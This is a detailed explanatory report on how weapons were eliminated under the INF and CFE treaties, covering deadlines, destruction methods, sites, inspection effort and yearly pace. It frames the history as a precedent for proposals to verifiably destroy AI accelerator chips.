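# Scale, cost and pace of weapons elimination under the INF and CFE treaties, and what they imply for destroying AI accelerators

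## What did the INF and CFE treaties require to be eliminated?

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) date from the end of the Cold War. The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The CFE Treaty required the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to cut their tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe to agreed ceilings. Both treaties set deadlines for the work and allowed foreign inspectors to watch it.

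People who propose international limits on artificial intelligence are now interested in the INF and CFE treaties. An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; the best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia sells for data centres. Advocates of limits compare these chips with missiles and tanks because chips are physical objects that states can declare and inspectors can count, whereas anyone who holds a trained model can copy it like any other file. Some proposals call for destroying chips, and the two treaties are among the few cases in which states destroyed large numbers of valuable machines in front of their rivals.

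### The INF Treaty

The dispute behind the INF Treaty began in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union started replacing its SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. In 1979 NATO decided to station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks on limits in the meantime. The talks broke down in 1983 and resumed in 1985. By July 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted a complete ban on intermediate-range missiles (over 1,000 kilometres) and shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres), according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. He and President Ronald Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

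The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal over a Russian cruise missile. The United States judged that the missile violated the treaty, while Russia insisted it was legal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

Each side had three years to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles, 18 months for the shorter-range ones, and six months for two types that it had tested but never deployed. The table lists these deadlines with the missile counts from the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) and the associated items listed in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the INF Treaty's elimination protocol, *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*.

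| Missile | Owner | Deadline after entry into force | Missiles eliminated | Other items on the elimination list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | US | 3 years | 234 | Launcher, launch pad shelter |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | US | 3 years | 443 | Launcher, launch canister |
| Pershing IA | US | 18 months | 169 | Launcher |
| Pershing IB | US | 6 months | None listed | None |
| SS-20 | USSR | 3 years | 654 | Launcher, launch canister, transporter vehicle, fixed launcher structure |
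| SS-4 | USSR | 3 years | 149 | Transporter vehicle, erector, launch stand, propellant tanks |
| SS-5 | USSR | 3 years | 6 | None |
| SS-12 | USSR | 18 months | 718 | Launcher, transporter vehicle |
| SS-23 | USSR | 18 months | 239 | Launcher, transporter vehicle |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | USSR | 6 months | 80 | Launcher, launch canister |

The INF Treaty listed existing missile types by name, separately from its definition by range. This mattered for the SS-23. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* reports the Soviet view that the missile had never been tested to 500 kilometres and was listed only because the Americans insisted. West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles met the definition but were not covered, because the treaty bound only the two superpowers. Chancellor Helmut Kohl therefore promised separately to dismantle them.

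The missile columns add up to 846 for the United States and 1,846 for the Soviet Union, or 2,692 in total, the figure most accounts quote. Missiles were about a third of the treaty-limited items (objects that the treaty counts and restricts) that the two sides had to eliminate. The State Department fact sheet lists 2,332 of these items for the United States and 5,439 for the Soviet Union. Launchers make up 289 and 825 of them, respectively. That leaves 1,197 American and 2,768 Soviet items of other kinds, such as canisters, vehicles and training equipment.

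Neither number alone is a good measure of work. Cutting an empty canister in half added one to the item total, and so did destroying a ballistic missile, whose stages a crew had to burn or blow up. The choice of unit changes the apparent pace of the programme by a factor of almost three. Accelerators raise the same problem, because an inspector might count chips, servers or whole racks.

The INF Treaty had to define what counted as one missile, because a ballistic missile can travel in pieces and a sealed canister may or may not have a missile inside. Under Article VII, if a missile's stages were stored or moved separately, the longest stage counted as a complete missile. So did a launch canister of the type used for an intermediate-range ballistic missile, unless its owner could prove to the other side that it was empty. For a cruise missile, the airframe was the unit. These rules spared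 inspectors from having to establish whether a given set of parts would fly.

The INF Treaty abolished a class of delivery vehicle without reducing the stock of nuclear explosives. Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements, and the warheads could then be used in weapons outside the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

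### The CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty covered conventional forces and aimed to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack across Europe. Twenty-two states signed it on 19 November 1990, 16 from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact. It applied provisionally from 17 July 1992 and entered fully into force on 9 November 1992. By then the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and successor states had taken over the Soviet obligations; 30 states attended the first review conference in 1996. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023 (Meduza, *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 2023). The NATO members responded by suspending the treaty, the United States with effect from 7 December 2023 (Sullivan, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023).

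The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, reproduced by the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, divides the weapons into five classes and sets the same ceiling for both groups of states in each class.

| Class | What fell into it | Ceiling for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Armoured vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a fully rotating gun of at least 75 mm | 20,000 |
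| Armoured combat vehicles | Troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and lighter vehicles with heavy guns | 30,000 |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm and above | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | Armed fixed-wing and variable-wing aircraft, and versions of them for reconnaissance or electronic warfare | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated aiming system | 2,000 |

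The ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so a Soviet tank in Siberia did not count. They also excluded weapons still being manufactured, weapons used only for research, museum pieces and equipment awaiting export. Another rule limited each country to about a third of the total in the area, which for tanks meant 13,300.

A ceiling by itself does not determine how many weapons anyone has to destroy. Each group divided its allowance among its members, and each state notified the others of its own maximum level in every class. The difference between what it held and what it could keep was its reduction liability, the number of weapons that it had to remove from the count. The treaty fixed the minimum in this way:

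reduction liability ≥ (the larger of holdings at signature and holdings at entry into force) − maximum level

Suppose a state declared 5,000 tanks when it signed, had 4,600 when the treaty took effect, and had a maximum level of 4,000. Its liability was 1,000 tanks, not 600, because the larger holding was the baseline. This kept states from shrinking their obligations by quietly disposing of weapons between the two dates. States had to notify their liabilities within 30 days of entry into force, and a state could later lower its figure only if others in its group took up the difference.

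The CFE treaty required each state to complete at least 25 percent of its required reductions in every weapon class within 16 months, 60 percent within 28 months, and all of them within 40 months. These periods began in July 1992, so the last deadline fell in November 1995. Because the percentages applied to each class separately, a state could not meet an early target by scrapping old artillery and leaving its aircraft until the end.

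### Elimination and reduction

Under the INF Treaty, "elimination" meant a fixed procedure. An inspector from the other side first confirmed the type and number of the items. The owner then burned, blew up, crushed or cut them as the protocol prescribed for that type. Launchers, for example, had to be cut apart at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt the pieces back together. An item left the count only after the head of the inspection team and a representative of the owner had confirmed the result in writing and the owner had sent a formal notification, which was due within 48 hours.

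Eliminating a missile under the INF Treaty generally meant destroying it, but there were exceptions to the usual procedures. Each side could launch up to 100 of its intermediate-range missiles in the first six months instead of destroying them on the ground. Inspectors could check training missiles after they were destroyed but had no right to watch the destruction. The protocol also covered items lost or wrecked in accidents.

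"Reduction", the CFE Treaty's term, is broader. It means removing a weapon from the count by any method that the treaty allows, and destruction was only the chief of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol* goes through the alternatives and their limits:

- **Conversion.** A state could turn certain types of tank and armoured vehicle into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and other civilian machines. For armoured combat vehicles the limit was 15 percent of the state's maximum level, up to 3,000 vehicles, or 150 if that was more.
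- **Static display.** One percent of the maximum level in each class, or eight items if that was more, could go on show with engines and guns disabled. Museums could also have two items of each type in working order.
- **Ground targets.** Tanks and armoured combat vehicles could serve as targets on firing ranges, up to 2.5 percent of the maximum level, along with 50 self-propelled guns.
- **Ground instruction.** Up to 5 percent of the maximum level for aircraft and helicopters could become teaching aids.
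- **Accidents.** Losses in ordinary training and operations could cover up to 1.5 percent of the maximum level in each class.

A state could also take certain trainer aircraft off the books by disarming and reclassifying them, and some attack helicopters by changing their category.

Most of the limits are percentages of what a state could keep, not of what it had to give up, so even small percentages could cover a large share of its reductions. A state with a maximum level of 4,000 armoured combat vehicles could convert 600, use 100 as ground targets, count 60 as lost in accidents and put 40 on static display. It could therefore avoid destroying 800 vehicles, provided that enough of them were of a convertible type. That is a tenth of a liability of 8,000 and four-fifths of a liability of 1,000.

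The 1996 review conference noted that the parties had reduced more than 58,000 pieces of equipment, but not all of these had been destroyed, and some were still being converted to civilian use. At Soviet insistence, a vehicle being converted into a crane, for example, counted as reduced once workers had cut up its gun and armour. The owner had to keep reporting it until the conversion was complete, and had to destroy it if the conversion never happened.

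Most of the alternatives resembled destruction in that they still involved cutting or disabling the weapon at a declared site, where the state could not refuse inspections. The general standard was that nobody should be able to use or restore the item for military purposes, except where the protocol provided otherwise. Destruction was also incomplete, since owners could salvage parts that were not on the list. Several states insisted on keeping the wings of their aircraft, so only the fuselage had to be destroyed.

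### The inspectors and the committees

The United States had no agency for this kind of inspection when it signed the INF Treaty. On 15 January 1988 Reagan ordered the Secretary of Defense to create one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, and the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) was established later that month. Under its first charter, OSIA inspected some 130 Soviet missile sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and escorted Soviet inspectors around the 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. It later took on the CFE Treaty, according to the U.S. Government Manual's *On-Site Inspection Agency* (1996), making it the only American agency with experience of both programmes.

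Disputes under each treaty went to a committee of its parties. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met in Geneva and also worked out the detailed inspection procedures. The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group (JCG) met in Vienna, and every member state had a seat. The JCG settled questions of interpretation, heard complaints about compliance, and could approve reduction methods that were not in the original protocol. States with large reduction liabilities had asked for that last power during the negotiations because they suspected that the agreed cutting and blasting procedures would be burdensome. The JCG decided by consensus, so any member could block a new method.

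## How were 2,692 missiles eliminated in three years?

The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union until the end of May 1991 to destroy their missiles, and they finished with less than three weeks to spare. Soviet crews destroyed the first, an SS-20, on 22 July 1988 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia, and blew up the last, also an SS-20, there on 12 May 1991. Between those dates the two countries together destroyed an average of 2.6 missiles a day. Most of the dates and totals in this section come from *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993) by Joseph Harahan, the historian of OSIA, the American inspection agency.

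The work began with 60 days of baseline inspections from 1 July 1988, in which each side visited the other's declared missile sites to confirm the numbers the two governments had exchanged. The Americans made 133 of these inspections and the Soviets 31. Without them, nobody could have known what share of the missiles had been destroyed as eliminations went on. The Soviet Union began eliminating missiles before the inspections ended, and by 31 August it had started at seven of its eight elimination sites.

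### The twelve sites and their methods

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections*, the two governments listed 12 elimination sites when the treaty took effect and assigned particular missiles or launchers to each. The United States used four sites, one of them in West Germany, and the eight Soviet sites were all inside the Soviet Union.

| Site | What it eliminated | Method | Finished |
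|---|---|---|---|
| Longhorn, Texas | 169 Pershing IA and some of the 234 Pershing II | Burning the motors, crushing the casings | Pershing IA 6 July 1989; Pershing II 6 May 1991 |
| Pueblo, Colorado | The rest of the Pershing II, and some launchers | Burning and crushing | Between June 1990 and May 1991 |
| Davis-Monthan, Arizona | 443 cruise missiles, 123 launchers | Sawing in half | 1 May 1991 |
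| Hausen, West Germany | Pershing II launchers | Cutting | 16 April 1991 |
| Kapustin Yar, Russia | 582 SS-20 | Explosives | 12 May 1991 |
| Chita and Kansk, Siberia | 72 SS-20 | Launching | By 30 November 1988 |
| Saryozek, Kazakhstan | 718 SS-12 and 239 SS-23 | Explosives | SS-12 25 July 1989; SS-23 27 October 1989 |
| Lesnaya, Byelorussia | 149 SS-4 and 6 SS-5 | Destruction on the ground | SS-5 August 1989; SS-4 22 May 1990 |
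| Jelgava, Latvia | 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles and their launchers | Cutting | 5 October 1988 |
| Stan'kovo, Byelorussia | SS-12 and SS-23 launchers | Cutting | 27 October 1989 |
| Sarny, Ukraine | 499 SS-20 launchers | Cutting | 28 May 1991 |

The figure for Kapustin Yar is the 654 SS-20s minus the 72 that the Soviets launched. Three of the sites (Hausen, Stan'kovo and Sarny) handled launchers and vehicles but no missiles. According to Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, each side had to keep its shorter-range missiles and their launchers at elimination sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart, so that a complete, usable force never sat in one place awaiting destruction. The Soviets therefore sent their SS-12 and SS-23 missiles to Kazakhstan and the launchers to Byelorussia.

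Soviet crews packed their solid-fuel missiles with explosives and blew them up. The US Army instead bolted each rocket motor to a stand, ignited it to burn off the fuel, crushed the empty casing and buried the remains on Army land. The Army considered this the safest and most efficient method, according to *The INF Treaty*, a 1989 talk by Roland Lajoie, OSIA's first director. Cruise missiles were simpler to destroy. The Air Force drained the fuel, then sawed each missile and its canister in half.

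Lajoie also said that the Americans burned all their Pershing missiles at home to spare their European allies any environmental worry, but cut up the launchers in Germany because flying them back would have tied up large transport aircraft. They sold the scrap in Germany.

The Soviets also eliminated missiles by launching them. The treaty allowed up to 100 such launches. They began on 25 August 1988 and fired 72 unarmed SS-20s from Chita and Kansk before the option expired at the end of November. American inspectors watched every launch. Lajoie reported that all 72 went off on time and that the crews never needed the standby missiles. The United States launched none because of the cost and complexity.

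### One elimination, from notice to signature

At least 30 days before each elimination, the owner had to tell the other side the site's name and coordinates and the estimated start and end dates, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The owner could not destroy anything until inspectors were there, so the start date in effect became their arrival date. The inspecting side then gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team landed. Both sides sent these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the two governments had set up in Washington and Moscow for such messages.

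An American inspection team usually assembled in Washington, flew to Frankfurt to pick up its equipment, and then went on to Moscow. Teams bound for the Soviet Far East went through Yokota air base in Japan and entered at Ulan-Ude. Soviet officials met the aircraft, checked that the equipment could not do anything beyond its stated purpose, and stayed with the team until it left. The inspectors could bring measuring tapes, scales, radiation detectors and cameras, but an escort had to take any pictures they requested, using an instant camera that produced a print for each side.

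On arrival, the inspectors received a schedule of the work and compared it with the notification. They then identified each missile. Lajoie described the inspection of the first SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, where the missile lay in its launch canister with both ends open and his inspectors measured it until they were satisfied that it was an SS-20. He remembered this inspection as taking place in August, but the official chronology dates it to 22 July. Once the team had certified a missile, everyone withdrew to a safe distance and the crew detonated the charges. The inspectors then had to walk back to the site and confirm that nothing usable remained, even when the result was plain from a distance.

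At the Army's Longhorn ammunition plant near Marshall, Texas, the steps followed much the same order, but the inspectors could stay closer to the hardware. At the opening event on 8 September 1988, a 12-man Soviet team examined two missile stages, watched workers bolt them to the test stands, and observed the firing alongside Vice President George Bush. Soviet inspectors also read the scales when American crews weighed Pershing II stages.

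The team had to hand over a written report in English and Russian within two hours of finishing, and the two sides had to settle the text within four. The report listed the items the inspectors had seen and any measurements, with photographs attached. Each side signed it and kept a copy. Richter notes that the signatories recorded facts and left their governments to judge whether the other country was complying with the treaty.

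Small discrepancies took up time. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted Soviet teams in the western United States, recalled two cases at Davis-Monthan. The Soviets spent about an hour discussing why some training missiles differed from others. They also found that a batch of canisters that had been overseas was 20 inches shorter than those in the official photographs, which raised the question of whether the Americans had an undeclared model. The Soviets accepted the explanations and put the facts in the report without calling them violations. Boyd estimated that about 75 percent of his own work on an elimination was logistics, such as lodging, meals, vehicles and secure areas. He planned for visits of about ten days.

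### The pace year by year

OSIA's chronology gives running totals at the end of each treaty year, which ran from June to May. Subtracting each total from the next gives the annual pace.

| Treaty year | Soviet missiles | American missiles | Total | Share of all missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–89 | 945 | 324 | 1,269 | 47% |
| 1989–90 | 701 | 171 | 872 | 32% |
| 1990–91 | 200 | 351 | 551 | 20% |
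| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 2,692 | |

Eliminations could not begin until inspectors arrived in July 1988, which left ten months of the first year. In those months the two sides destroyed about four missiles a day. The Soviet programme then declined steadily, while the American one slowed in the second year and was busiest in the third.

Harahan's book also contains a second set of figures that disagrees with this one. Its chapter on eliminations has a table for each country showing how many missiles of each type the country had destroyed by the end of each year. For the first year, the Soviet rows add up to 1,022 and the American rows to 333, while the chronology gives 945 and 324. The Federation of American Scientists has a clean copy of the Soviet table with the same numbers, so the discrepancy does not come from misreading the scanned book.

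The discrepancy seems to come from two rows where someone entered the final total a year too early. The Soviet table has all 149 SS-4s destroyed by the end of May 1989, but the same chapter dates the last of them to 22 May 1990. The American table, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, has all 169 Pershing IAs destroyed by the end of May 1989, but the last one burned on 6 July. If every other row is right, the Soviets had destroyed 72 SS-4s by the end of the first year and the Americans 160 Pershing IAs, which makes both countries' totals match the chronology exactly. This is an inference, but two other facts support it. The tables and the chronology agree for the second year, at 1,646 Soviet and 495 American missiles. And Lajoie, speaking about a third of the way through the three years, put the Soviet share at about 46 percent, or roughly 850 missiles, which is closer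 to the chronology's 945 than to the table's 1,022.

The chronology is therefore the better guide. Using the tables instead would move 86 missiles from the second year to the first, overstating the first year's pace by about 7 percent, but would not change the final total.

### How much one site could do

Site throughput, the number of items a site destroys in a given time, varied more than would be expected from the methods used. The table shows each site's throughput as the number of missiles eliminated there divided by the days between its first and last eliminations.

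| Site | Missiles | Days | Missiles per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saryozek | 957 | 452 | 2.1 |
| Chita and Kansk together | 72 | 97 at most | 0.7 |
| Kapustin Yar | 582 | 1,024 | 0.6 |
| Longhorn, Pershing IA only | 169 | 301 | 0.6 |
| Davis-Monthan | 443 | 925 | 0.5 |

Saryozek destroyed more than a third of all the missiles covered by the treaty in under 15 months. According to Harahan's table, it destroyed 600 in the first ten months, about two a day, and 357 in the last five, about 2.4 a day. Kapustin Yar used the same method at little more than a quarter of that rate. Part of the gap may be because Kapustin Yar was destroying SS-20s, which were much larger than the SS-12s and SS-23s at Saryozek. The rest is due to the deadlines, since Saryozek had 18 months to finish and Kapustin Yar had three years.

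A Pershing had two stages, each with its own motor, so the Texas figure of 169 missiles meant 338 burns, or a little over one a day. People living near the plant said the ground shook a couple of times a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Town Gives Up Quiet for Peace*. The article gives 847 as the number of motors Longhorn had to destroy, but this must be the figure for the whole country. The American data exchanged before the signing listed 418 second stages for the Pershing family, according to Richter, which implies about 836 motors in all, and Pueblo was to burn 400 of them.

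At Pueblo the pace also depended on the weather. The state health department's permit allowed the Army to burn motors only in a west wind of at least 4 miles an hour, which would carry the exhaust away from the city. On the first day, in December 1988, calm air held up the work for 25 minutes while ten Soviet inspectors waited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The delay was short, but it came from a rule set by a local regulator that had no part in the treaty. Harahan's map of the American sites marks the Pueblo schedule as "weather constrained". If the site worked right up to the deadline, 400 motors would come to only about 14 a month, or seven missiles.

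At Davis-Monthan, the Air Force destroyed missiles in batches, so the long-run average rate is misleading. It collected a batch, flew in the inspectors and sawed around the clock, usually for 48 hours over a weekend. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Begins Cruise Missile Destruction* reports that for the first batch, in October 1988, crews used hand-held power saws to cut up 41 missiles, 41 canisters and seven launchers in front of 11 Soviet inspectors. If that took Lajoie's figure of 48 hours, they cut about 20 missiles a day and nearly two objects an hour. But Soviet teams came to the base for only 17 elimination sessions in two and a half years. If each session took two days, the saws ran on about 34 days out of 925, so the speed of cutting had almost no effect on how long the job took.

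### What set the pace

The INF Treaty's deadlines mattered most. Both sides had to eliminate all their shorter-range missiles by 30 November 1989, when the Soviets had 957 to eliminate in total and the Americans had 169. This explains most of the rush in the first year and a half. The Americans finished almost five months early and the Soviets about one month early.

The treaty made the early deadline easier to meet by requiring each side to move its deployed shorter-range missiles to the elimination sites within 90 days of entry into force, and the rest within 12 months, and to keep them there. Saryozek therefore had a large stock on site and could work without interruption.

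Intermediate-range missiles arrived for elimination less regularly. The treaty required each side to withdraw them from deployment areas in complete military units, such as a battery of Pershing IIs, a flight of cruise missiles or a regiment of SS-20s. A unit had to come off duty, prepare its missiles for transport and get them to the elimination site, with no more than 25 days for the journey. As a result, the United States destroyed these missiles in bursts separated by quiet periods.

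Warhead parity was another constraint. Each American intermediate-range missile carried one warhead against the SS-20's three, so a simple missile-for-missile schedule would have left the Soviets ahead until the end. The negotiators instead set ceilings in warheads for the 29th month after entry into force, which ended in October 1990. Richter lists four of them:

- 171 warheads on the missiles that deployed launchers could carry
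- 180 warheads on deployed missiles
- 200 warheads on the missiles that all launchers, deployed or not, could carry
- 200 warheads on all missiles, deployed or not

The last of these was the tightest limit on how many missiles could remain. It allowed 200 warheads, enough for 66 SS-20s with three warheads each, so the Soviet Union had to have destroyed at least 588 of its 654 by the end of October 1990. It had destroyed 454 by the end of May, which left at least 134 for the next five months, or about 27 a month. The United States could keep 200 missiles because each of its missiles carried one warhead. It had destroyed 326 of its original 677 by the end of May, so it had to destroy at least 151 more in the same five months. Lajoie told his audience in 1989 that there were no intermediate goals for these missiles, but the ceilings in effect set them.

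In May 1990, the Soviets still had 200 SS-20s with 600 warheads, while the Americans had 351 missiles with 351 warheads. The Soviets had destroyed a larger share of their missiles but still had more warheads. Five months later, the treaty's ceilings limited each side to 200 warheads on its remaining missiles, which it then had about six months to destroy.

The two sides had agreed to destroy every missile at least 15 days before the final deadline, which meant by the middle of May. They would use the remaining days to withdraw and destroy the re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads on their way down. The United States destroyed its last cruise missile on 1 May and its last Pershing II on 6 May, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 12 May. Only launchers and vehicles remained for the final two weeks.

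The other side's inspectors had to be present at eliminations, so neither country could catch up by working in private. Nor could either switch sites without a month's notice. The inspection requirement did not slow the Soviet programme much, because the Soviets scheduled eliminations almost continuously for the first two years and American inspectors were nearly always in the country. At Davis-Monthan it shaped the whole schedule, since the Air Force saved up missiles until there were enough to justify a visit.

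### The inspection effort

OSIA sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations between 1988 and 1991, or about one team for every 14 of the 1,846 missiles. The teams also watched the destruction of launchers, canisters and vehicles. Dividing all 5,439 Soviet items on the State Department's list by the number of teams gives about 42 items each. This slightly overstates the work, because inspectors saw some training equipment only after the Soviets had destroyed it.

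The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) assigned 64 teams to escort Soviet inspectors at the American eliminations, or about 13 missiles a team. Its *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives higher counts of elimination inspections, 137 by Americans and 109 by Soviets, and does not explain the difference. On those figures, an American team saw 13 or 14 missiles and a Soviet team about eight. Only the ratio for American teams is therefore fairly solid.

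The treaty allowed up to 20 inspectors at an elimination but only ten on most other visits. Many elimination teams had about ten people. Nine Americans watched the last SS-12 explode, and ten watched crews cut up the last SS-23 launchers. Twenty went to the last SS-20 elimination, which was also a ceremony. If each team had ten people, the Soviet eliminations required about 1,300 individual trips, or one for every 1.4 missiles. The trips also required air crews and staff at the US embassy in Moscow to meet the planes.

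How long a team stayed depended on the site. At Davis-Monthan, each team came for one batch. At Longhorn, 29 Soviet teams came in succession, each staying about a month. If every team had stayed a month, inspectors would have been at the plant for roughly nine-tenths of the 32 months between the first burn and the last. Ten or more Americans escorted each team, at least matching the inspectors in number.

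A lieutenant colonel or naval commander usually led an American team, with a civilian deputy who knew the Soviet Union. The team also included two linguists, technical specialists and analysts from other government agencies, and several young officers and sergeants from the Pershing and cruise missile units that were then disbanding. Lajoie thought the leader mattered more than any specialist.

OSIA's first 40 or so military staff reported for work on 8 February 1988, less than five months before the first inspection, and early estimates of its eventual size went up to 400 people. Between April and June they rehearsed full-scale mock inspections at 31 American missile sites. Harahan gives 241 staff for 1990 and 517 for 1991. The 1991 staff can't all be attributed to the INF Treaty, because in June 1990 the agency also took on preparations for the nuclear testing, strategic arms and CFE treaties.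 According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, it reached 760 people at some point between 1991 and 1994, after the eliminations were over. Staff numbers of 241 or fewer are therefore the better measure of what the INF programme needed, although they cover all kinds of inspection and leave out contractors and the soldiers at the sites who did the cutting and burning.

On the day of his 1989 talk, Lajoie had 87 Americans on inspection duty in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets had 41 people at American bases. About 30 on each side were monitoring a factory rather than watching eliminations.

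### Watching the factories

Destroying missiles accomplishes little if the owner can make new ones, so the INF Treaty also banned production. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years to check, day and night, what left it. The Americans monitored Votkinsk in the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the SS-20, while the Soviets monitored Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made Pershing II rocket motors. Both teams began work in July 1988.

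Votkinsk was the harder case, because the plant still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover. The SS-25 looked much like an SS-20 from outside, and its second stage was within six inches of the same size. The Americans worried that the plant might ship an SS-20 inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25. The inspectors therefore stopped every railcar big enough to hold a missile, measured it and examined the canister. They could have a canister opened eight times a year. They also had cameras, ground sensors to detect vehicles, and an infrared device that compared each vehicle's outline with an SS-20's.

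The Moscow Times (2012) notes that OSIA hired contractors to supply the inspection work and provide some of its staff. Most of the 30 people at Votkinsk were civilians supplied by Hughes Technical Services, working under five OSIA officers. The team worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building and lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres, which they could leave only with an escort and 24 hours' notice. The arrangement at Magna mirrored this one, with Soviet inspectors at a main gate and two smaller exits around a fenced-off part of the Hercules complex.

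The most serious monitoring dispute Harahan records was over CargoScan, a large X-ray scanner the Americans had built at Votkinsk to look through railcars and canisters. It was ready for use early in 1990, but in late February Soviet officials raised objections about tape storage, joint operating procedures and radiation safety. On 1 March a railcar came out with a missile, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the car sat under guard in an American building while the two governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets took it away unscanned, and two more railcars left that day after only manual checks.

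Secretary of State James Baker lodged a formal protest. A small team from Washington then spent five days at the plant with Soviet officials, and they agreed on procedural changes that met the Soviet objections without weakening the scanner. The scanner began regular use on 21 March. Harahan calls the dispute the one major exception to a smooth second and third year. Eliminations continued in the meantime, and the last SS-4 was destroyed on schedule two months later.

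Lajoie pointed out that his inspectors, both at the factories and at the elimination sites, could go only to places on the declared list and compare what they found with what was listed. To find undeclared missiles, the United States relied on satellites and other remote sensors, which he called far more important than inspection. The figure of 2,692 is therefore an exact count only of the missiles that the two governments declared and destroyed before witnesses. Richter notes that it excludes missiles of the same types held by West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria. Those governments chose to scrap theirs between 1991 and 2002, with no INF inspectors present.

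## How were tens of thousands of tanks, guns and aircraft reduced in 40 months?

The CFE Treaty gave its members 40 months, from 17 July 1992 to 16 November 1995, to cut their weapons to the agreed levels. According to *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997), they reduced 47,424 weapons in that time. That is 39 a day, fifteen times the average pace under the INF Treaty. Many more countries shared the work, and tanks have no rocket fuel to burn off. Owners also did not have to wait for foreign inspectors, who could watch any reduction but did not have to be there for it to count.

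### How many weapons, and how many destroyed

Wallner counts the 47,424 weapons reduced from July 1994, but he must mean 1992, since he also puts reductions at about 35,000 by November 1994. The 47,424 were 95 percent of the weapons due for reduction, so the full obligation was about 49,900, which is probably the source of the common round figure of 50,000.

The table compares Wallner's figures with two other sets. The liabilities at signature come from *Reduction Years*, a chapter of a history of the American inspections that the Federation of American Scientists has put online. The last column comes from *Residual Levels*, another part of the same history, and shows the net fall in holdings between July 1992 and November 1995.

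| Class | NATO liability, 1990 | Eastern liability, 1990 | Reduced by November 1995 | Net fall in holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 5,949 | 13,191 | 18,295 | 22,174 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 4,631 | 12,949 | 17,435 | 26,203 |
| Artillery | 2,334 | 6,953 | 9,349 | 12,495 |
| Combat aircraft | 0 | 1,572 | 2,096 | 3,494 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 0 | 249 | 488 |
| Total | 12,914 | 34,665 | 47,424 | 64,854 |

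(The printed total for Eastern tanks in *Residual Levels* is ten lower than the sum of the country figures, so the table uses the sum.)

The net fall of 64,854 weapons is much larger than the 47,424 reductions because it includes every weapon that left the treaty area for any reason. The clearest case is the United States, whose holdings in Europe fell by 8,128 although it destroyed only 639 old tanks and four howitzers there. It gave another 2,810 weapons to Greece, Turkey, Spain, Portugal and Norway, which took on the obligation to make the reductions. Most of the rest left Europe as the American services shrank after the Cold War. Russia, Poland and Ukraine also cut more than the treaty required because they could not afford to keep the equipment. The net fall therefore measures how much Europe disarmed, but the number of reductions is the better measure of the work done under the treaty.

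Even the lower figure includes weapons that were converted, put on static display or otherwise reduced without being destroyed. It does not show how many, but the limits on those methods allow a rough estimate. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* let a state convert tanks equal to 5.7 percent of its maximum level, up to 750. Ground targets, accidents and static display could cover another 5 percent. Applied to the 40,000 tanks that the two groups could keep between them, these allowances come to 4,280, less than a quarter of the 18,295 tanks reduced. Minimum allowances for small states could raise this number, and the 18,295 may include some of the 2,450 tanks that NATO members gave each other. Even so, states probably destroyed more than half of the tanks reduced.

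The same calculation for armoured combat vehicles gives 12,000 out of 17,435, so the limits alone do not show that states destroyed most of the vehicles. But few models qualified for conversion.

Two higher totals are also cited. The 1996 review conference announced more than 58,000 reductions. It probably counted weapons that Wallner left out, such as those Russia had destroyed east of the Urals. If both had counted the same set of weapons, states would have reduced more than 10,500 in just over six months, or about 54 a day, which is faster than at any time before the deadline.

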